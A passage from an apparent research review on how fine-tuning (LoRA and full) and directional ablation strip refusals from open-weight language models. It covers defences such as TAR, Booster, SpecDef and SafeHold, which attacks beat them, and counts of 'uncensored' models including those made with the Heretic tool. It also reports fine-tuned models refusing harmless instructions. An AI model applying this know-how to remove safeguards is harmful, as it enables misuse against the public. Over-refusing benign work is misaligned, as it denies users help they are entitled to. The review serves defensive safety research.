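| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05 | 0.05 | 7.80 | 70.4 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 54.5 | 9.3 | 53.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70 | 0.00 | 7.15 | 56.8 | 6.3 | 53.4 |

Full fine-tuning probably did not erase the models' knowledge, despite their very low MMLU scores. Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU's four-choice questions, so a model that scores 9% must often be giving no valid answer. Mou and colleagues read some of the responses and found that these models frequently refused harmless instructions. With full fine-tuning, adding ordinary examples to the training data raised Llama's MMLU score to 63.4%, but jailbreaks then succeeded 15.3% of the time.

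The two studies disagree about chat models, possibly because they used different training data and tests. They agree that a low-rank change can teach at least some models to refuse. This suggests that removing refusals takes no more complex a change than adding them, but neither study tested removal. The result also doesn't mean that LoRA always makes a model refuse more precisely. Mou and colleagues also tried preference training on safety data, and with that method LoRA reduced jailbreaks much less than full fine-tuning did in all three models.

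### How much an adapter can store

An adapter could still fail if it were too small to hold what the training data teaches. Thinking Machines ran experiments that can be used to estimate this limit, although they tested ordinary tasks and not refusals. They tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate each time. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning until the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. Learning then became less efficient, and it slowed sooner at lower ranks.

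Thinking Machines cite earlier work on synthetic data in which a neural network could store about 2 bits of information per parameter. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, less than 0.04% of the model, so it could hold up to about 6 million bits. Thinking Machines also estimate that memorising a typical training set takes at most about 1 bit per token. If the 1,350 harmful examples in the TamperBench experiments averaged 200 tokens each, memorising them all would take about 270,000 bits. Even at ten times as many bits per token, the examples would take up less than half of the adapter's capacity. The capacity estimate is rough, because the 2-bit figure comes from very long training, but it leaves a wide margin. Learning to comply in general should also take much less information than memorising every answer.

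A similar calculation applies to reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines argue that a response with a single reward provides about 1 bit of information, however long it is. One of their mathematics experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, so the rewards provided about 320,000 bits. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in their reinforcement learning experiments, even at rank 1. Harmful reinforcement learning would therefore probably need little capacity too, but this is inferred from experiments on mathematics problems.

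Rank matters especially little in short training runs. LoRA's correction is (α/r)BA, where BA is a sum of r rank-1 terms, one for each column of B and the matching row of A. Dividing by r turns that sum into an average. At the start of training, all the terms have the same expected size, so adding more does not change the expected average. Thinking Machines found that early learning curves were almost identical across ranks. Harmful fine-tuning often takes few steps, so a low rank may not slow it down much.

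Comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning depend heavily on the learning rate. Thinking Machines confirmed on 14 Llama and Qwen models that the best rate for LoRA is ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, though it has no satisfactory theory for why. In preliminary results, the ratio was closer to 15 for runs of under about 100 steps, probably because changes to LoRA's A matrix have almost no effect until its B matrix has grown from zero. A fixed ratio of ten could therefore still put LoRA at a disadvantage in comparisons of short harmful fine-tuning runs.

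### Intruder dimensions

Two methods can reach the same accuracy and still leave different marks on the weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for such marks using singular value decomposition. This splits a matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with its own directions (singular vectors) and strength (a singular value). They compared the singular vectors before and after fine-tuning. A vector y in the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if it resembles none of the original vectors x₁, x₂ and so on:

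max over i of cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The researchers choose the threshold ε. In Llama-2-7B models trained on code or mathematics, LoRA produced intruder dimensions among the strongest singular vectors at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 on mathematics. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing directions, while low-rank LoRA added strong new ones.

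When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened these new directions, called intruder dimensions, after training, the models recovered much of their earlier ability to predict ordinary text and lost very little accuracy on the new task. Models trained with LoRA on one task after another accumulated intruder dimensions and tended to forget more of the earlier tasks.

Shuttleworth and colleagues studied classification, code, mathematics and instruction following but did not measure refusals, so their results do not show whether intruder dimensions contribute to removing safety training. The dimensions also appeared after training on harmless data, so finding them in a model would suggest that someone had used LoRA, but not that the training was harmful.

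### Which method forgets less

Forgetting here means losing abilities that the new training data does not exercise. It matters to an attacker who wants a capable model and to a customer who wants to keep all the original model's abilities. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics and measured forgetting by its average score on three tests of commonsense reasoning and science. After instruction tuning on code, the model scored 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with rank-64 LoRA. After tuning on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 with full fine-tuning and 0.567 with rank-256 LoRA.

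To check whether LoRA had forgotten less only because it had learned less, Shuttleworth and colleagues compared small models that had reached the same accuracy on their new tasks. LoRA still usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, but it forgot more with some combinations of learning rate and α. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found that ordinary LoRA lost a substantial amount of earlier ability and proposed a penalty on certain weight changes that recovered about four percentage points.

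Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the methods differently. Most experiments use the learning rate that gives each method its best score on the new task. Liu and colleagues kept results from a range of rates and from different points during training, then compared how much each method forgot for a given amount of learning. In their GPT-2 experiments, every LoRA model had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning had the same advantage when they trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics.

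The two sets of results are compatible. When Liu and colleagues used only the best learning rate for the new task, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA forgets less. Full fine-tuning can also forget less with a lower learning rate, but it then learns somewhat less of the new task. Full fine-tuning's advantage depended on using the same kind of optimiser as in pretraining, and the evidence at 7 billion parameters comes from one dataset.

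Liu and colleagues also offer an approximation that shows why counting trained parameters cannot settle the matter:

forgetting ≈ ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

Here Δθ is the total change to the weights, and H describes how sharply the pretraining loss rises in each direction. A small change in a steep direction can cause more forgetting than a large change in a flat one. LoRA restricts the form of Δθ but does not ensure that the change avoids steep directions.

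None of these experiments on forgetting measured refusals. The direct comparisons on LLaVA and Llama-3 slightly favor full fine-tuning over LoRA for preserving refusals during ordinary fine-tuning, contrary to what the older results might suggest. One possible reason is that H describes the loss on pretraining text, while refusals come mainly from later safety training. A change to the weights can remove refusals while barely affecting the prediction of ordinary text, as Arditi and colleagues' edit did.

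## Tests of defences against both methods

Developers who release a model's weights cannot yet stop a determined attacker from removing its refusals by fine-tuning. When Hossain and colleagues tested defences built into open models before release, none withstood the full set of attacks, which included both LoRA and full fine-tuning. A vendor that runs the training itself can do more to preserve refusals. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) cut the average attack success rate after training on purely harmful data, from 95% to 23%, with a defence called SafeHold. They tested it only with LoRA, so we don't know whether it would work as well with full fine-tuning.

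### Who can apply a defence

A developer can apply a defence before release by changing how the model learns to refuse. The defence is then part of the weights, so it could in principle protect downloaded models as well as those a vendor fine-tunes. During fine-tuning, a vendor can add safety examples, change the loss, or restrict how the weights move. After fine-tuning, it can try to repair the model before serving it. These later defences protect only models that a vendor trains.

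### How release-time defences work

With TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues proposed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the developer rehearses attacks during safety training. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful data, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights to reduce

L_ability(θ) + λ · L_safety(attack(θ))

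Here θ stands for the original weights and attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated attack. The first term keeps the model useful, the second penalises unsafe behaviour after the attack, and λ sets the balance between them. The aim is to find weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. But a developer can simulate only some attacks, for a limited number of steps, and an attacker can choose others.

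Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, proposed a cheaper version that looks only one step ahead. If h(θ) is the loss on harmful examples and g is its gradient, the developer adds this penalty to the ordinary safety loss:

λ · [h(θ) − h(θ − s · g/‖g‖)]

The expression in square brackets is how much one harmful training step of length s would reduce the harmful loss. If the loss would fall from 3.0 to 2.8, the penalty is 0.2λ. Making this reduction small slows the start of an attack but doesn't directly limit what happens over hundreds of steps.

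Other defences change the model's activations. Circuit breakers train the model so that its activations on harmful text point in a different direction than before, while those on harmless text stay close to their original values. CRL extends this method with contrastive learning, which pushes the activations for harmful and harmless text apart. These methods can stop a model from completing a harmful answer, but further training can change the activations again.

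### TamperBench's tests of release-time defences

Hossain and colleagues first attacked five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the defences' developers. One used circuit breakers, one used CRL and one used TAR. The other two were trained while their activations were disturbed, in one case by removing the refusal direction. The attacks raised every model's StrongREJECT score above 0.74 with little loss of general ability.

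CRL helped somewhat against benign fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Both models averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks. TAR lowered the highest score by 0.12, but the released TAR model was much less capable even before any attack, scoring about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight points of this loss came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

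The loss of ability makes TAR's result harder to interpret. A less capable model can get a lower StrongREJECT score without refusing any more often. With a starting score of 0.18, the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy also allows a loss of only about 10 correct answers on 560 questions, so chance could disqualify some successful attacks.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B), using the default settings from the original papers. They ran the same search for effective attacks on all 21 combinations of defence and model. The table summarises the results for the malicious attacks.

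| Defence | Effect on the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| TAR | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two models |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70 on the Llama models |

CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the models' capabilities the most, lowering the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so these scores are no better than random guessing. A developer would have no reason to release a model in this state, and attackers could still make it comply with harmful requests.

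Default settings might have put the defences at a disadvantage, as they can with LoRA, so Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a version of TAR called TAR-V. They used a weak LoRA attack for this tuning, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, because several of the defences were designed for weaker attackers. After finding the best defence settings, they searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the newly defended models.

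Tuning the defences helped against the weak attack. The score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B with Booster, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR-V. Booster was less effective on the Llama-3-8B base model, where the score fell from 0.56 to 0.41. But the strong LoRA attack reached at least 0.82 against every defended model, whether or not the defence had been tuned.

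Tuning also reduced the loss of ability in five of six cases. With Booster, for example, the loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 14 MMLU-Pro points to 8. A vendor that limits the length of training jobs and removes most harmful data might accept the remaining loss in exchange for this protection. These limits would not apply to a downloaded model.

These results are much less encouraging than those in many of the defences' original papers. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps. According to the review, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when outside researchers tested them. A defence can appear strong because the people testing it chose a poor learning rate for the attack.

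### Making training slower

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took a more mathematical approach in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They tried to make further training so slow or unstable that an attacker would give up, without changing how the model behaves if nobody trains it further.

The speed of training depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Take a loss of ½Lw², where w is a single weight and L is the curvature. The slope is Lw, so a training step with learning rate η changes w to

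w(1 − ηL)

If ηL is greater than 2, w grows with every step and training diverges. A model's loss has different curvatures in different directions, but training normally uses the same learning rate for all of them. If the highest curvature is 1,000,000, η must stay below 0.000002. Each step then removes less than 0.0002% of the remaining error in a direction with a curvature of 1.

Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, deliberately creates steep directions. It splits a weight matrix into directions and their strengths, multiplies the largest strengths by a large number, and inserts a second matrix that cancels the multiplication. In a model with a single weight of 1, this would be like replacing the weight with 1,000 × 0.001. The output stays the same, but adding 0.001 to the second number doubles the output, whereas adding 0.001 to the original weight would have raised it by only 0.1%.

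SpecDef changed scores on four general tests by at most one point, even with a multiplier of a billion. A multiplier of 1,000,000 made every harmful fine-tuning run on Llama-3.1-8B diverge at all five learning rates, but with 10,000 some runs could still succeed. Rosati and colleagues counted a run as diverged when the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, had doubled. Divergence leaves the attacker with a damaged model, but they can start again from the original weights.

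The researchers also tested SpecDef against LoRA on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. Without the defence, LoRA took an average of 193 to 580 steps to score 60% on the task, depending on the learning rate. A multiplier of 10,000 made every run diverge within about 10 steps. A multiplier of 1,000 was too small, and at the lowest learning rate it seems to have made the attack faster. The average score reached 67% after 16 steps, although at least one of the three runs had diverged. Larger gradients speed up learning as long as training stays stable, so a weak version of this defence can help an attacker.

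The number of layers treated may matter as much as the multiplier. Rosati and colleagues normally treated five randomly chosen layers, and report that treating ten in gpt-oss-20b takes under 15 seconds. A treated matrix and its cancelling matrix together do what the original matrix did, so, apart from rounding, the loss responds to changes in the untreated layers as it did before. LoRA trains only the matrices that receive an adapter, so it could avoid the defence if all of those were in untreated layers. Full fine-tuning normally changes every layer, though an attacker could freeze some. Treating more layers reduces this weakness, which may be serious, because Lee and colleagues removed most refusals from four of six models by training only the last one or two layers.

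Rosati and colleagues do not claim that SpecDef is secure. An attacker who recognises the paired matrices can merge them and recover the original. The researchers also proved that every defence of this general kind has a more basic weakness. An attacker can reduce the largest strength in the model from M to M^(1/k) by spreading it over k layers instead of one. With k = 3, a strength of 1,000,000 falls to 100. The model grows in proportion to k, so the attacker needs more memory and computation, but these requirements rise much more slowly than the multiplier.

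In a test on a 360-million-parameter model with every layer treated, undoing a SpecDef multiplier of 10 million required about ten times as many parameters as the defended model had. Memory use rose from 1.63 GB to 9.30 GB, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These demands would be a much greater obstacle with a very large model, but would not stop a well-funded attacker. SpecDef also slows training on harmless data, so it would remove one of the main reasons for releasing weights. Rosati and colleagues see it mainly as protection against accidental loss of safety.

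### Whether resistance to one method carries over to the other

Full fine-tuning can make any change to the weights that LoRA can. A guarantee that no weight change up to a certain size could remove refusals would therefore cover both methods, unlike the rank-limited guarantee that Lermen and colleagues proposed. None of these release-time defences offers either kind of guarantee. They make certain training runs less effective, but LoRA and full fine-tuning can change the weights in different ways to produce the same behaviour.

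The TamperBench averages limit how much the results for the two methods could have differed. Four of the malicious attacks used LoRA and two used full fine-tuning, and the average may also include the embedding attack. If a defence lowered the average by 0.04 and affected only the LoRA attacks, it would have lowered their scores by at most about 0.07 each. If it affected only the full fine-tuning attacks, it could have lowered their scores by up to 0.14 each. So Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD can't have given strong protection against one method while failing against the other, unless they also made some attacks more effective.

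In other settings, a defence can work much better against one fine-tuning method than another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested Obliviate, a defence against backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase activates), with LoRA and with an older PEFT method that inserts small trained layers into the model. In one test, Obliviate reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 14.2% with inserted layers, but only to 79.1% with LoRA. In another, the rate fell to 43.3% with inserted layers and stayed at 100% with LoRA. These experiments used RoBERTa, a small model that classifies text and has no refusals to protect, but the results are a reason to test a defence with each fine-tuning method that an attacker or customer might use.

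A defence's effectiveness can also depend on the type of training. Feng and colleagues designed TokenBuncher to protect released models against harmful reinforcement learning, which needs some variety in the model's responses. TokenBuncher trains the model to be much more certain about each token when it responds to harmful requests, so that its responses hardly vary. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the answers and does not need this variety, so there is little reason to expect this mechanism to protect against it, whether the attacker uses LoRA or full fine-tuning.

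### Projecting the update away from safety

A vendor can inspect or restrict the change to the weights directly. Safe LoRA, which Hsu, Tsai and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares each layer of the safety-trained model with the same layer of the base model. The difference, V = W_aligned − W_base, shows how post-training changed the layer. For a LoRA update ΔW, the vendor computes

ΔW_safe = CΔW, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

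and ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. Multiplying by C keeps mostly the part of the update that lies along directions that post-training changed strongly. If CΔW points in nearly the same direction as ΔW, the vendor leaves the layer alone. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it replaces ΔW with CΔW.

Safe LoRA needs no safety data or extra training, and a vendor can apply it to a finished adapter. Its weakness is that V includes everything post-training changed, such as how the model follows instructions and holds a conversation, so an update can lie along V without being safe. Despite its name, the method does not require ΔW to have a low rank, so a vendor could also apply it to a fully fine-tuned model.

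SaLoRA, from 2025, restricts the update during training instead. The vendor first uses harmful prompts to find directions in each layer's output that seem important for safety. If the columns of U are these directions, each at right angles to the others and scaled to length 1, the adapted layer is

W' = W + (I − UUᵀ)BA

leaving out the usual scaling constant. This is the operation Arditi and colleagues used to remove the refusal direction from a model's weights, but here it removes the safety directions from the update and leaves the original weights alone.

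Li and colleagues tested SaLoRA on two small chat models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. After training on 5,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, Llama refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with standard LoRA. Qwen refused 99% with both, so there was little damage for SaLoRA to prevent.

Next, the researchers made 250 of the 5,000 examples (5%) harmful. For Llama, the attack success rate was 96% with standard LoRA and 84% with SaLoRA. For Qwen, it was 94% and 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance because the test had only 100 requests. Even the lower rates are too high for a vendor to rely on SaLoRA to stop a customer who submits harmful data. Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in layer freezing, since training could break refusals by changing unfrozen parts of the model.

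### Teaching refusals during the customer's training

Some vendor-side defences keep training the model to refuse while it learns from the customer's data. Lisa alternates between training steps on the customer's data and on safety data, and discourages the weights from moving too far during either. Li and colleagues mixed 200 harmful examples into 2,000 training examples for classifying film reviews. With Lisa, the share of harmful responses fell from 89% to 78.5% for the Llama chat model and from 90% to 77.5% for Qwen, with no loss of task accuracy.

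SafeHold combines the customer's objective and the safety objectives in each update. The vendor prepares eight harmful requests and one standard refusal before seeing the customer's data. It then trains an adapter to minimise

L_customer + 0.6 · L_anchor + 1.0 · L_refusal

The anchor term measures how far the model's first-token probabilities on those eight requests have moved from the original model's. The refusal term is the ordinary training loss on every token of the standard refusal. Tian and colleagues included the full refusal because a response that opens with a refusal can still become harmful. After harmful fine-tuning, one model had a probability of at least 0.9 of opening with a refusal on 32 requests, but it went on to give harmful content in 22 of those cases.

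Tian and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples and tested them on three sets of requests for malicious code. The table shows averages across the five models. The last column gives the share of ordinary programming problems in HumanEval that the models solved at the first attempt.

| Defence | When applied | Attack success rate | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
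| None | – | 95.1% | 38.2% |
| Vaccine | Before fine-tuning | 93.9% | 35.1% |
| SafeMERGE | After fine-tuning | 82.8% | 34.5% |
| SBR | During fine-tuning | 73.1% | 36.8% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | Several stages | 49.8% | 33.4% |
| Lisa | During fine-tuning | 47.4% | 34.8% |
| SafeHold | During fine-tuning | 23.1% | 48.4% |

SafeHold made the models safer on these tests than they had been before training, when their average attack success rate was 52.0%. The models also refused only 2.7% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Both parts of the defence contributed. The attack success rate was 71.9% with the anchor term alone and 43.3% with the refusal term alone.

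SafeHold's protection varied between models. On one of the three tests, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 97.2% to 9.6%, but for Mistral-7B it fell only from 96.6% to 44.9%. The method was also sensitive to the weight on its refusal term. When Tian and colleagues halved this weight, the average rate for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rose from 34.8% to 69.7%, and when they doubled it, the rate rose to 59.2%. The chosen weight gave the lowest average for all five models on the same tests used for the main results, so the 23% may be somewhat optimistic.

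SafeHold's loss formula could also be used with full fine-tuning, since it depends only on the model's output probabilities. But full fine-tuning could change the model's weights in ways that eight requests and one refusal do not constrain, and the LoRA results do not show whether the same coefficients on the safety terms would be enough. The defence also requires a vendor to enforce it, because a customer with a copy of the original weights can train without the two safety terms.

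### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge it withholds. A developer could instead filter the most dangerous material out of the pretraining data to try to keep the model from ever learning it. Fine-tuning could then make the model comply, but its answers would be poorly informed. An attacker would have to teach it the missing knowledge, which takes suitable data and probably much more training than removing refusals does.

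Rosati and colleagues tested one such model, from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They fine-tuned it and several other models on material related to WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge, until the models answered 60% of the questions correctly. Developers had tried to remove this knowledge from some of the other models after pretraining, a process known as unlearning.

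At the highest of five learning rates, an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B model reached 60% in about 10 steps. A model treated with ELM, an unlearning method, took 20 steps, and one defended with TAR took 66. The filtered model took 126, even though it started with a higher score (41%, compared with 20% for ELM and 29% for TAR). At a learning rate one third as high, the filtered model had reached only 48% after 510 steps, while the ELM and TAR models had passed 60% within 70.

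Unlearning probably leaves much of the knowledge in the weights, where a little training can recover it. Filtering seems more durable, but the comparison overstates its advantage if the filtered model was also harder to train for unrelated reasons. Rosati and colleagues note that even the unfiltered version of this model failed to learn at the lower learning rates. 126 training steps is still a small obstacle, although a multiple-choice score of 60% is far from the expertise needed to use the knowledge dangerously.

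The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning could matter more for a filtered model than for one that only refuses, because LoRA has learned less than full fine-tuning from large amounts of new text. An attacker might therefore need a higher LoRA rank or full fine-tuning to restore a whole field of knowledge, which would raise the cost of attacking a large model. Rosati and colleagues do not report a comparison of the two methods on the filtered model, so this is a prediction.

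Filtering also has limits that fine-tuning tests cannot measure. It suits knowledge, such as details about dangerous pathogens, that developers can identify and separate from useful material. It does much less to prevent harassment, fraud or malicious code, which mostly require ordinary writing and programming skills. Users can also give a capable model the missing information in a prompt or connect it to a search engine. For most requests in StrongREJECT or AdvBench, developers would still have to rely on refusals, which, on current evidence, users can remove once the weights are public.

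## Modified open models in circulation

People have published thousands of open models with their refusals removed, and many of the newer ones were made by directional ablation, which needs no training. Among the models made by fine-tuning, LoRA appears to be far more common than full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning of either kind may no longer be the main way to remove refusals from a downloaded model.

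### The adapter census

Taraghi and colleagues collected the records of 834,963 models on Hugging Face to find out which PEFT methods people use. They kept only models that had a PEFT label and an adapter configuration file, which a user needs to run the adapter. LoRA accounted for 96% of the 49,982 configurations they could retrieve, and Prompt-Tuning came second with 640 configurations.

People who publish a separate adapter therefore almost always use LoRA. The census can't show how many people use full fine-tuning, because the filter excluded fully fine-tuned models. Subtracting the adapters, which made up about 6% of the records, doesn't give the number either, because the other 94% include original releases, compressed copies, and LoRA models whose makers merged the adapter before uploading.

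The census also doesn't show how many adapters remove safety training. The most common training dataset in the records, listed for 432 models, was a set of tweets for classification, so at least some of the adapters serve ordinary purposes. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), over half of the models on Hugging Face have no model card, the page that describes a model, and fewer than 30% list the model they came from.

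Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked specifically for models without safeguards. They started from models and datasets that they had already labelled, then trained a classifier to label others from their descriptions and their links to one another. By July 2025, they had identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. Training or fine-tuning had produced 1,620 of these, and the makers of 562 gave the exact method:

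- 523 used PEFT, including 358 that named LoRA and 134 that named QLoRA
- 27 used full fine-tuning
- 12 used training of another kind that updates every weight

PEFT outnumbered full fine-tuning by about 19 to 1, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the compute needed to update every weight. The other 1,058 makers didn't specify a method. An adapter's files identify the method automatically, so LoRA users may be more likely to specify theirs, and the true ratio could be lower.

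### Adapters and full checkpoints as files

An adapter is much easier to share than a full checkpoint, the complete set of a model's weights. At 16 bits per weight, Llama-3.1-8B takes up 16 GB, while a rank-16 adapter on all its large matrices takes up about 84 MB. A person can send the adapter through ordinary messaging services or upload it again in seconds after a takedown.

An adapter does nothing without the model it was made for, and its configuration file normally tells a hosting platform which model that is. Adapters also take less work to test than full checkpoints. A platform could load one copy of Llama-3.1-8B and run a set of harmful requests through thousands of adapters in turn, whereas it would have to load each full checkpoint separately. Removing the original model from the platform would be much less useful, since anyone who already has a copy can keep using the adapter.

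Merging a LoRA adapter into the model leaves the platform no adapter file to inspect. If the platform knows the original model, it can still subtract the original weights from the merged ones and check whether the difference has a low rank, as a LoRA change would. A low-rank difference doesn't show what the training was for, or even that someone used LoRA, because directional ablation also leaves a low-rank change. Quantising the merged model makes the pattern harder to find because it adds rounding errors to every matrix.

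Users also combine models by averaging or otherwise mixing their weights. They call this model merging, but it is different from merging an adapter into its own base model. Lin and colleagues found 744 uncensored models made this way. A platform tracing such a model has to look for several parent models. Repeated modification is also common enough to matter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face went to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original release.

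A platform that screened only adapters would miss most uncensored models. Of the 11,598 in Lin and colleagues' collection, 8,647 were compressed copies, nearly all of them quantised versions of complete models.

### The growth of ablated models

In Lin and colleagues' data from July 2025, models made by training or fine-tuning outnumbered ablated ones by about three to one (1,620 compared with 548). By May 2026, the order seems to have reversed. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story carried by WXXI News that month, reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 ablated models, up from about 600 in 2024. It also cited research by NCITE, a counter-terrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that ablated models outnumbered models with safeguards removed by other methods.

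The story gives NCITE's conclusion without the numbers behind it, and ablated models are easier to count than fine-tuned ones because their makers often put the method in the model's name. Even so, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, points to the same conclusion. It links the recent growth to Heretic, a free program that automates directional ablation. Heretic accounted for none of the new uncensored models in October 2025 and 55.5% of them in November. The average number of original models published each month rose from 89 before the program's release to about 338 afterwards.

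Before Heretic, ablating a model required knowing how to find and edit directions in its activations. Fine-tuning required less knowledge but needed training data and more computing power. Heretic automated ablation and so removed its main disadvantage, which would explain why people switched to it so quickly. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times investigation also from May 2026, describes how the newspaper's staff used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

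Weidmann also said that, by his own count, people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model, but downloads are not a count of users, since one person or automated system can download the same model many times.

Lin and colleagues report that 25 uncensored models had over a million downloads each, with almost 20 million for the most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1. That model and two others in their top five are Mistral's own releases. These three had few safeguards to begin with, so their downloads are weak evidence of demand for models modified to remove refusals.

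The published totals count different things, and some include compressed copies. The last row comes from Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

| Source | Date | Models counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Uncensored models, including copies and some original releases | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
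| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Ablated models | Over 6,000 |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with Heretic, by its developer's count | Over 3,500 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | Over 6,500 |

The rise from 6,000 to 6,500 between May and July isn't a growth rate, because the July figure covers more tags. 10a Labs' totals come from a single pass by GPT-5 over the search results, and no person checked how often it was right. These models are also a small share of those on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models there, and 6,000 would be about 0.3% of that number.

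Fine-tuning still has uses that ablation lacks, because ablation can stop a model from refusing but doesn't teach it anything. Lin and colleagues found fine-tuned models whose makers wanted better performance in offensive cybersecurity or erotic role-play. Some makers use both methods. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model that combined fine-tuning with a form of directional ablation. But a defence that withstood both LoRA and full fine-tuning would be of limited use against someone who only wants to remove refusals, unless it also withstood ablation.

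### How completely published models comply

Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to each model in a sample of published modified models, 12 for each method of modification. Fine-tuned models answered 78% of the requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 21% for their originals. Ablated models answered 68%, compared with 13% for their originals. The two increases were almost equal, but with 12 models per group and different originals in each, the test can't show which method works better. It also doesn't separate LoRA from full fine-tuning.

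Published models thus often keep some refusals that researchers manage to remove when they search for the best settings. The compressed models in the sample answered 68% of the requests and their uncompressed originals answered 72%, so a copy small enough for a laptop is about as compliant as the model it came from.

More recent ablated models may refuse less. A pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, published in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), found almost no safeguards on ablated open-weight models.

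### Takedowns and surviving copies

Hugging Face mostly responds to reports about uncensored models and doesn't screen them before publication, according to Lin and colleagues. Of their 11,598 models, 1,916 carried the platform's "not for all audiences" tag. Hugging Face's documentation explains that the tag puts a notice in front of a model's page, which visitors can click through. Stokel-Walker reports that the platform removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, while many others with the same kinds of tags stayed up. A model's advertised purpose is easier to judge than its weights, but an uploader can leave the purpose out.

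Uncensored models also tend to be taken down only after copies have spread. 10a Labs found that other users repackaged each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times, usually in compressed formats that run on home computers. Users made about 1,800 such copies of one producer's 192 models. Hugging Face no longer hosts the account that had published 936 compressed models, the second-largest number in the data, but 10a Labs says that copies of its models remain elsewhere. A third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms.

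In a parallel case involving image models, the model-sharing site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people, and 404 Media later found that users had re-uploaded some of them to Hugging Face.

Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies of modified models, while more than 1,000 accounts produced the modified models themselves. Action against those three accounts would affect more models than action against any three producers. The effect might not last, because compression is routine and other users could take it over.

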